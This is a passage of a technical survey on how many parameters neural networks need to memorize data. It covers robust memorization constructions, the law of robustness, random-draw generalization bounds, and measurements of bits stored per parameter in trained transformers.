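An earlier, much simpler construction in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) works for every ratio below 1. The paper measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so the balls are cubes. The labels are positive integers. For each data point, the network computes a score that equals the point's label throughout its cube and falls to 0 before reaching any cube with a different label. The network outputs the largest score.

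For example, take two points on a line, 0 with label 1 and 1 with label 2, and let μ = 0.4. The scores at x are 1 − 5·max(0, |x| − 0.4) and 2 − 10·max(0, |x − 1| − 0.4). At x = 0.6, the left edge of the interval around the point 1, the first score is 1 − 5·0.2 = 0 and the second is 2.

The network handles one data point after another, copying all d input coordinates from layer to layer. It has 2N hidden layers of width at most 3d + 1 and (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 non-zero parameters. For a million points in 100 dimensions, about 1.2 billion parameters are non-zero, out of about 180 billion in a fully connected network of this shape. Kim and colleagues count every weight, including the zeros, so they list the same construction at Nd² instead of Nd.

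The weights grow like 1/(λ − 2μ), where λ is the smallest distance between differently labelled points, so they become unbounded as the cubes get close to touching. For two classes, Yu and colleagues avoid this with a network of about Nd·log d non-zero parameters whose output changes no faster than 2/λ anywhere. No function that fits labels of −1 and 1 can have a lower maximum rate of change, since its outputs must differ by 2 at two points a distance λ apart. They also proved that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can robustly fit a given dataset is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

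### The price of a smooth fit

The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope. If it is small, a small change in the input can't change the output much. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that any function with P parameters that fits N noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(Nd/P). A fit with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 therefore needs about Nd parameters, d times as many as the old rule of one parameter per data point.

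Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network that fits a million points in 1,000 dimensions must have a slope of at least 32 somewhere if it has a million parameters, and at least 10 if it has ten million. Bringing the slope down to 1 requires a billion parameters.

The law rests on three assumptions:

1. The function depends smoothly on its P parameters, and these are no larger than a power of N and d.
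2. The inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average at nearly every input.
3. The labels contain noise, and the function fits them more closely than the noise level allows any fixed rule to do.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before the data. Suppose the labels are random, −1 or 1. In high dimensions, a function with small L is nearly constant, so it can be close to −1 on many inputs or to 1 on many inputs, but not both. For at least one of the two labels, the chance that the function is close to that label at a random input is at most about e^(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all N points is at most about e^(−Nd/L²). A class of functions is therefore likely to contain a fit only if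 it has at least about e^(Nd/L²) members. P parameters of moderate size give about e^P noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so P must be at least about Nd/L², up to the same factors.

Because this argument counts functions, it also limits the total number of bits in the weights. A fit with a slope of order 1 needs at least order Nd bits, compared with N for fitting two labels with no limit on the slope. Using weights with more digits can get around the limit on P, but not the limit on total bits. Bubeck and Sellke give an example of three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law as stated.

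The law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart with high probability, so one can fit them by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each, which takes N(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the points to P/N dimensions first extends the trade-off to smaller parameter counts P.

The law's relevance to real images is much less certain. Bubeck and Sellke compared it with published experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, in which networks trained to resist small perturbations improved sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. If the images are assumed to vary in 15 to 150 dimensions instead of the 784 dimensions of their pixels, the law predicts one to ten million parameters. They call this comparison highly speculative, and its result depends mostly on the assumed dimension.

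Later papers have weakened the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry for bounded inputs but loses the factor d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) keeps the factor d for distributions with heavier tails, but only while P, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most about 61N. A smooth fit has far more parameters than that. Beyond this limit the guaranteed slope is smaller, and the bound on the size of a smooth fit drops from about Nd to about N√d. Peter also constructs heavy-tailed distributions where this loss in slope actually occurs.

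For one hidden layer, the limit on the size of the weights is unnecessary. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that a ReLU layer of W units that fits N noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(N/W), up to one logarithmic factor. Each unit bends the output along one hyperplane. Bends on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, and if the slope of a function never exceeds L, it cannot change by more than 2L at any bend. The network therefore equals one with moderate weights, however large its original weights were, so the counting argument still applies. Smooth fitting with one hidden layer takes about one unit per data point, and Shmalo shows that 2N units are enough when the points are well separated in high dimensions.

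### Fitting the sample and predicting the rest

In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how often a memorizing network correctly labels new inputs from the same distribution when the two classes are separated by a fixed distance.

One of their theorems concerns the smallest networks. If the inputs are not too concentrated anywhere, then for every sample of N points, some network with about √N parameters fits the whole sample but has an accuracy of at most 51 percent on new data. The proof modifies the construction by Vardi and colleagues. It picks a region that contains no data points and where the true label is 1, and adjusts the middle stage so that the last stage processes inputs from this region as if they were stored points with label −1. More data does not prevent this, because any finite number of points leaves room between them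 for errors.

They also prove that for every width there is a distribution in a higher dimension on which no network of that width is more than 51 percent accurate, whether or not it fits the sample. The result is weaker than it sounds because each width needs its own specially designed distribution.

The same paper also shows that for every distribution with separated classes, there is a number K such that K parameters are enough to fit any sample from it, however large. Networks of this size that fit the sample generalize once it has about K² points, ignoring logarithms, because their VC dimension is too small for them to fit that many examples and still generalize badly. But K can be exponentially large in the dimension, and no efficient algorithm finds these networks unless P = NP. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that does generalize, using order N²d parameters, but it does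 worse than ordinary training on CIFAR10.

### Drawing a fitting network at random

The 51 percent result shows that bad fits exist, but not how common they are. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, draw all weights uniformly at random from a fixed range, keep only the settings that fit the data up to a small tolerance, and study how well a typical remaining network predicts. This procedure is infeasible for large networks. But unlike training, it has no preference for simple solutions, so any accuracy in the networks it keeps comes from the architecture.

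Suppose a small network of width w and depth d₀ computes the true labels, and the random network has width W and depth L. Madhow and Wang proved that the random network's error rate is at most of order w·d₀·W·L/N, up to logarithms. An argument based on VC dimension would give W²L²/N, so their bound replaces one factor of W·L with w·d₀.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. A large network can imitate a small one in many ways. Suppose a layer of 100 units follows another layer of 100, and 10 units in each reproduce the small network. The 100 weights between these working units must be close to their values in the small network. The 900 weights from working units to the other 90 must be tiny, and those 90 units need very negative biases to keep them at zero. The remaining 9,000 weights come from units that are always off, so they can have any value. Because 90 percent of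 the weights are free, the good solutions fill a large volume.

A network that is wrong on a fraction t of all inputs fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−tN), so the volume of parameter space occupied by inaccurate networks that fit the examples shrinks as N grows. Once N is large enough, these networks occupy less volume than the accurate ones.

The first half of this argument fails when labels are noisy, because the small network does not fit them. To fix this, Madhow and Wang add what they call a memorization gadget, a narrow network that corrects the small one at the corrupted points and changes almost nothing elsewhere. For each corrupted point it adds a bump that depends only on the first input coordinate. The bump rises over a length ℓ, stays flat for ℓ and falls over another ℓ, which takes four ReLU units. If m points are corrupted, each of the L layers builds the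 bumps for about m/L of them. The gadget also has a source and a collation channel.

The bumps can be extremely narrow. For 1,000 points whose first coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, a length ℓ of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ is small enough, with 99 percent probability, that no bump touches another data point. With 100 corrupted labels, the bumps then cover about one millionth of the interval. The corrected network fits the wrong labels and gives the small network's answer on all inputs outside the bumps. It therefore generalizes, even though its slopes of about 3 × 10⁸ make it far from smooth.

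The network that fits the noise is still fairly small, and the volume argument also applies to it. The error rate is now at most about W(wL + m)d₀/N. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, this bound becomes roughly W times that fraction at suitable depths and sample sizes, which is useful only when the noise rate is well below 1/W. The bound also grows with log N, so it holds for a range of sample sizes but not as N goes to infinity.

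The gadget appears only in the proof, and Madhow and Wang do not expect a random fitting network to contain one. The theorem does not describe trained networks, but under its assumptions it shows that fitting noise is compatible with predicting well for most weight settings, not just a few carefully built ones.

This does not conflict with the 51 percent theorem, which needs only one bad network. The two results also differ in the size of the weights. The random-draw bound grows with the logarithm of the largest allowed weight. For a million points and 56,183 layers, allowing weights as large as 14,112-digit integers puts the bound far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

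### Networks sized to the data

The constructions so far must handle any labelling, so their size grows with N even if the two classes are two tidy clusters. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, start from the dataset and build a network only as large as its geometry requires. Their network has two hidden layers of threshold units, and their algorithm works for two classes, here called plus and minus:

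1. Draw random hyperplanes, one for each unit of the first layer, until every pair of a minus point and a plus point has a unit that is off at the minus point and on at the plus point.
2. Pick a minus point at random and look at the first-layer units that are off there. Add a second-layer unit that counts how many of these are on at a given input, and that fires if the count is lower than at every plus point.
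3. Remove all minus points on which the new unit fires. If any are left, return to step 2.
4. Answer "minus" if at least one second-layer unit fires, and "plus" otherwise.

Take the minus points 0, 1 and 2 and the plus points 5 and 6 on a line. Suppose the four first-layer units are on for x > 0.5, x > 3, x > 4 and x < 1.5. If step 2 picks the point 2, the last three units are off there. Two of these three are on at each plus point, one is on at 0 and 1, and none are on at 2. A single second-layer unit that fires when fewer than two of them are on therefore covers all three minus points and neither plus point.

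The number of random hyperplanes separating two points tends to grow with the distance between them. With many hyperplanes, each second-layer unit therefore fires in approximately a ball around its chosen point, extending to the nearest plus point. Away from the data, the network outputs minus on the union of these balls, so it labels an input minus if the input is close to a minus point and far from all plus points. The √N network does not have this property.

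The size of the network depends on how many balls it takes to cover each class, where balls must be small near the other class but can be large far from it. If M balls cover the minus class and M′ cover the plus class, the second layer needs at most M units. The first layer needs about (R/δ)·log(2MM′) units, plus a term for how spread out the points inside the balls are, where R is the radius of the whole dataset and δ is the smallest distance between ball centres of opposite classes. These bounds do not depend directly on the number of data points, and they hold even for infinite classes.

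Dirksen and colleagues ran experiments on Two Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interleaved half circles. The first layer had to grow with the sample size up to about 800,000 points, and after that a network of constant size fitted any number of points.

In the worst case, each ball contains one point and the second layer needs one unit per minus point. This happens whenever labels alternate along a line, although a network that folds the line fits a million such points with 121 parameters. The algorithm is efficient for data that forms clumps, but it cannot exploit a repeating pattern.

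Real images fall in between. When the algorithm separated the handwritten digits 1 and 9 in MNIST, the second layer stopped growing as the sample grew. For 1 and 8, it kept growing almost in proportion to the number of images, and for most other pairs it did not level off completely either. Dirksen and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be too small to show the full shape of its classes.

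## What training finds, compared with what exists

The constructions compute a network's weights directly from the dataset. Practitioners instead start from random weights and use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that gradient descent will find them. *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (2017) points out that the error can have exponentially many local minima, settings that no small step improves, and that finding the best weights is NP-hard in many cases.

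We therefore need experiments to tell whether depth saves parameters in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues showed that training can fit random labels when parameters are plentiful, but not how few parameters are enough. In later, more precise experiments, trained networks stored a roughly constant number of bits per parameter, and adding depth changed that number only a little.

### Random labels at equal size

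Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured how many examples a trained network can fit. They trained a network on a small random sample of images. If it labeled every image correctly, they reset the weights and trained on a larger sample, continuing until the network failed. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the error, so that a run that stopped too early didn't count as a failure.

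Most of their tests use 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. With random labels, both fully connected and convolutional networks fit fewer images than they have parameters, and the number of images grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. (A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.)

To compare depth with width, they enlarged residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They added either more blocks or more channels, the convolutional counterpart of units. Adding blocks let the networks fit more images per extra parameter than adding channels did, with both true and random labels. Depth also has an advantage in the constructions, but a much larger one. A network that used its depth as the constructions do would fit more labels than it has parameters.

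The positions of the inputs also matter more in training than in the constructions, where halving the separation δ requires only one more binary digit per input. Replacing the images with random noise increased the number of examples that both kinds of network could fit. Like Zhang and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images lie far apart. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) reports a similar effect for handwritten digits. A small trained network fitted random labels poorly on the original images, but adding a little noise to each image made the fit very accurate. The paper's explanation is that the original images vary in too few directions.

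Park and colleagues trained five residual networks, each with about 50,000 parameters, on CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The deeper and narrower the network, the higher its training accuracy. But the researchers used the true labels, so deeper networks may have done better partly because they recognised the patterns in the images more easily.

They also varied the width from 5 to 30 channels and the depth from 5 to 50 blocks. Networks with 15 channels exceeded 99 percent training accuracy on CIFAR10, while those with 5 channels did not. They had proved that fully connected networks of width 3 can be enough to fit a dataset exactly. They see no contradiction, since the theorem concerns which weights exist and the experiment depends on which weights gradient descent finds.

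### A transformer with about √N parameters

Most of the recent measurements concern transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer represents each token in a sequence, which is a word or piece of a word, by a vector. It alternates two kinds of layer. A feed-forward layer applies the same small fully connected network to each token's vector separately. A self-attention layer adds a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors to each token's vector. Only self-attention layers pass information between tokens.

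Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer of width 14 with Õ(√N) parameters can fit N sequences with one label each. Different tokens must be at least δ apart. The sequence length, the number of labels and 1/δ may grow no faster than a power of N. The network has no information about token order, so two sequences must share a label if they contain the same tokens and end in the same token.

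The construction has three steps:

1. A feed-forward network gives each token a number. The tokens a, b and c could get 1, 10 and 100.
2. A single self-attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence. The sequences aab, abb and abc then have the averages 4, 7 and 37, so the average identifies the sequence.
3. The network combines the average with the last token into one number, and a second feed-forward network looks up the label for that number with the method of Vardi and colleagues.

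Kajitsuka and Sato prove that N tokens are enough to distinguish N sequences, so the first step does not need a separate number for every token in the language. They also prove that the network can return 0 for all other tokens, and they choose the numbers so that a network with about √N parameters can produce them.

The parameter count hardly depends on the sequence length n, because the same weights process every token. A fully connected network that reads a whole sequence needs at least d·n input weights. Kajitsuka and Sato also prove a lower bound of order √N parameters, so their construction is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

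If every token in every sequence has its own label, there are nN labels, and the construction needs Õ(√(nN)) parameters. This count is also optimal up to logarithmic factors for transformers whose attention picks only the highest-scoring token, but whether it is optimal for standard attention is an open question. Kajitsuka and Sato identify the feed-forward layers as the bottleneck. One attention layer that averages its inputs is enough to identify each token's context, and most of the parameters are needed to map those contexts to labels. Fitting data with a transformer is therefore the same lookup problem as before, and it again requires weights with about √N digits.

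### Bits per parameter

To compare trained transformers with this theorem, we can measure how much arbitrary data they store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token is one of 2,048 possibilities, so it carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. The sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The amount stored is the number of bits that the model's predictions save when encoding the data.

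Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger datasets until the stored amount stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They tested models with one, two, four and eight layers. Here are some of their results for models of similar size, trained with 16-bit numbers:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 185,000 | 3.74 |
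| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 128 | 469,000 | 3.61 |
| 8 | 64 | 535,000 | 3.19 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 2.88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.06 million | 3.53 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.86 million | 3.49 |

The single-layer model stores more per parameter at the two smaller sizes, and the deeper models store more at the largest. The results show no sign of a parameter saving that grows with depth. Since gradient descent may miss better weights, these figures are lower bounds on what the models could store.

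In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used facts instead of random tokens. They generated biographies of imaginary people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Each biography contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the person's name. They used a model's accuracy on these facts to calculate the minimum number of bits its weights must contain.

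After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models with one million to half a billion parameters, whatever their depth or width, except that single-layer models stored slightly less. After only 100 exposures per fact, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Even models with no feed-forward layers reached about 2 bits after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can store facts too.

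The constant depends on the model and how it is trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers trained on random data, again with a nearly linear relation between size and storage. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of language models from the facts they know, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

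These capacities are far below the number of bits in each weight. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, average storage rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained weights to 8 bits without losing any capacity, though rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Training therefore keeps the information in the first few digits of each weight, whereas the √N network needs thousands of digits. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, fitting N arbitrary labels takes on the order of N parameters at any depth.

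### Random facts, with more width or more depth

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) obtained results that seem to break this rule in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* Their facts have the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Paris, capital of, France). With n entities and three relations, they pick a random object for every combination of subject and relation, giving N = 3n facts of log₂n bits each. The model reads the subject and relation and has to output the object.

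Each entity and relation is a single token with its own vector of length d, the width of the transformer. These vectors form the embedding table, which the model uses for both input and output.

Basareh and colleagues search for the smallest width at which one layer fits all N facts. Starting at d = 32, they halve the width until training fails, then narrow down the boundary between success and failure. Training succeeds if the model gets every fact right for 50 steps in a row within 40,000 full-dataset steps. They repeat the search from three random starting points for each training setup. They use an optimizer to try 60 setups for each of two learning-rate schedules, varying choices such as the step size and the penalty on large weights.

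When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the step size and the batch size, the smallest width d grew with the number of facts N like N^0.73 to N^0.77. With the full search, it grew logarithmically, from 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920, averaged over the three runs. The best fit is d = 2.756·ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09. A statistical test on all the datasets rejects a power law, but the same test on only those of up to 6,240 facts does not.

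With the width fixed at 8, a search for the largest number of facts a model can fit found 730 with one layer and 4,850 with sixteen. The fitted power law is N = 870·L^0.652, where N is the number of facts and L is the number of layers, but a logarithmic curve fits better. The test rejects growth proportional to L but doesn't reject either of these curves.

The layer of width 19 that seems to fit 49,920 facts has only 4,617 parameters, but the embedding table has another 316,217, so the width result saves fewer parameters than it appears to.

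### What the embedding table holds

The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even with 32 bits in each weight, the layer's 4,617 parameters could hold at most 148,000 of them. The embedding table must hold the rest, and it grows with the dataset because every new entity adds a row. Counting all parameters gives the following:

| Facts | Smallest width | Parameters in the layer | Parameters in the table | Bits per parameter |
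|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 190 | 60 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 2,700 | 29,900 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 2.18 |

The logarithmic growth in width follows from a constant number of bits per parameter. Each new entity adds three facts, or 3·log₂n bits, to the dataset and d parameters to the table. For the largest dataset, that is 42 bits and 19 parameters, or about 2.2 bits per parameter. If parameters can hold no more than that, d has to grow like log n.

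Basareh and colleagues report that the table's share of all parameters rises from 25 to 99 percent, and that storage per parameter levels off between 2.04 and 2.19 bits, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Their result is therefore compatible with the √N lower bound, even though the parameters outside the table grow only like (log N)². Counting all its parameters, the largest model has more than six per fact.

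The width needed to fit 9,216 facts also depended on the vocabulary. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table had 48 times fewer rows, and the width had to rise to 45. The table holds 99 percent of the parameters in the first model, and the layer holds about three quarters in the second. Storage per parameter is similar, at about 2.2 bits in the first model and 1.8 in the second.

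The depth experiment looks similar once the table is included:

| Layers | Facts | Parameters in the layers | Parameters in the table | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 888 | 1,971 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 1,760 | 4,237 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 3,504 | 6,851 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 6,992 | 8,797 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 13,968 | 12,957 | 1.9 |

From one layer to sixteen, the parameters grow by a factor of 9.4 and the stored bits by a factor of 8.9. The exponent of 0.65 describes how the number of facts grows with the number of layers, so it does not mean that deep models waste their parameters.

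A few of the models in Basareh and colleagues' width and depth experiments happen to be almost the same size, although the experiments did not match parameter counts. Eight layers of width 8 fit 3,290 facts with about 15,800 parameters, while one layer of width 12.7 fits 3,120 with about 15,300. Two layers of width 8 fit 1,580 facts with about 6,000 parameters, while one layer of width 10.3 fits 1,560 with about 6,800. Depth saves about an eighth of the parameters in the smaller pair and almost nothing in the larger pair.

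The deeper models might have stored more with longer training. The median successful run converged after 51 percent of the step budget for single-layer models, and after 77 to 91 percent for deeper models.

Two further results show that the figure of about 2 bits per parameter is not universal. A newer architecture, OLMo-3, fitted 6,240 facts at width 6, where the GPT-2 architecture needed 14.3. OLMo-3 therefore stored roughly 5 bits per parameter if it uses one embedding table for input and output, and 2.7 if it uses two. The second result is that an embedding table stores little if the layers around it are not trained with it. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), a two-layer transformer learned a random mapping from pairs of integers to integers. It stored 2.9 bits per parameter when fully trained, and 0.4 bits per trainable parameter when the layers were frozen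 at their random starting weights and only the embeddings were trained.

### Writing facts into a layer without training

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for writing facts into a feed-forward layer. Each fact links a key vector to a value vector, such as the vector for "France" to the vector for "Paris". The layer stores the facts correctly if its output for each key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other.

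Their layer first turns an input x into m numbers, φ(x), each the product of x's dot products with two fixed random vectors. The output weights are the sum, over all facts, of v times φ(k). For a query x, the output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by φ(k)·φ(x), which is approximately (k·x)². For keys of length 1 in random directions, this weight is about 1 for the matching key and close to 0 for the others. Garcia and colleagues call this a Hebbian memory, after the principle of strengthening the connection between things that occur together.

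When the layer compares the right value with a wrong one, each unrelated fact still adds a random error of about 1/√(md). With F facts, these errors add up to about √(F/(md)), which must stay below 1 for every key and every wrong value. The layer therefore needs m·d of order F log F, and it has about 3md parameters.

With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the counting bound also requires order F log F parameters at any depth. One wide hidden layer is close to the best possible order in this setting, although the random construction needs a further logarithmic factor in total bits when the weights have limited precision. Depth can therefore save at most logarithmic and constant factors.

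For a single wide layer, gradient descent finds smaller solutions than the known constructions. The best construction by Garcia and colleagues, which chooses the matrices by least squares instead of at random, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent on the same facts. Inside a one-layer transformer, it needs at most three times as many. An earlier construction needs 10 to 104 times as many as theirs. For very deep networks, however, the known constructions do far better than training has so far.

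Garcia and colleagues also found that a layer has to recall facts even when the key is slightly wrong. Attention distorts the key a little, so a layer that is only just correct on the exact keys fails inside a transformer. The network with about √N parameters would handle distorted keys badly because it is correct only in tiny windows around the data points.

### Why narrow, deep networks are hard to train

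Gradient descent can almost never pack labels into the binary digits of one weight. The zigzag function that reads the i-th digit has 2^i pieces, and the gradient gives the correct direction only within one piece. Adjusting the thousandth digit requires a step smaller than 2^(−1,000), while changing the first digit requires moving the weight by a large fraction of its range, so no single step size works for both.

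Very narrow networks can also lose the signal before training begins. Suppose the weights start at random values that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the biases start at zero. For a given input, each ReLU unit is then off with probability 1/2, and all the units in a layer of width W are off with probability 2^(−W). If any layer is entirely off, the network outputs zero for that input, and the example produces no gradient. In a network of width 12 with 47,879 layers, the size that fits a million points, the signal from a given input reaches the output with a probability of about one in 120,000. Widening the network to 22 units per layer, with 24,553 layers, raises that probability above 99 percent.

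Residual connections also prevent a layer from blocking the signal when all its units are off, because each block passes on its input. They don't help with precision, though. If each of 47,879 layers multiplied the copied input by 1.0001 instead of 1, the final copy would be 120 times too large, and the network would look up the wrong labels.

The difficulty appears at much smaller depths. In experiments by Basareh and colleagues on width-8 models with residual connections, 10.3 percent of eight-layer runs reached a perfect score and then lost it within 50 steps, compared with 2.9 percent of single-layer runs.

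Narrow networks with one hidden layer are also hard to train. *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (2022) considers networks with between N/d and N units, which have enough parameters to fit the data, and proposes a modified training method because ordinary training works poorly at these widths. It also cites a proof by Amit Daniely that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, can fit nearly all of N random points with order N/d units. For random data and one hidden layer, training can therefore come close to matching the thin-slab constructions, which need the same order of units.

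### Benefits of depth that arbitrary labels leave out

Nearly all the labellings that the constructions must handle are patternless, but practitioners train networks on labels that follow rules. Much of the benefit of depth may come from those rules. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that the convolutional networks they tested could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but far fewer randomly labelled ones. The larger this difference was, the smaller the gap between a network's accuracy on training images and on new ones, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks. The theory does not explain these results because it treats a true label and a random one as the same amount of information.

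Basareh and colleagues also built datasets in which one relation follows from two others, as "grandmother of" follows from "mother of" and "parent of". With 360 or more facts, these datasets needed a smaller width than random ones, even with one layer. The advantage disappeared when they tuned the training less carefully. They cite Xingwu Chen and Difan Zou, who found that one attention layer is enough to memorize sequences, while reasoning and generalization take at least two or three. Unlike a lookup, a deduction needs the result of one step as the input to the next.

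Depth does not always improve predictions either. When Park and colleagues made their 50,000-parameter networks deeper and narrower, accuracy on new images rose for the house numbers and fell for CIFAR10. Once a network could fit the training images, making it wider improved its accuracy on new images more than making it deeper did.
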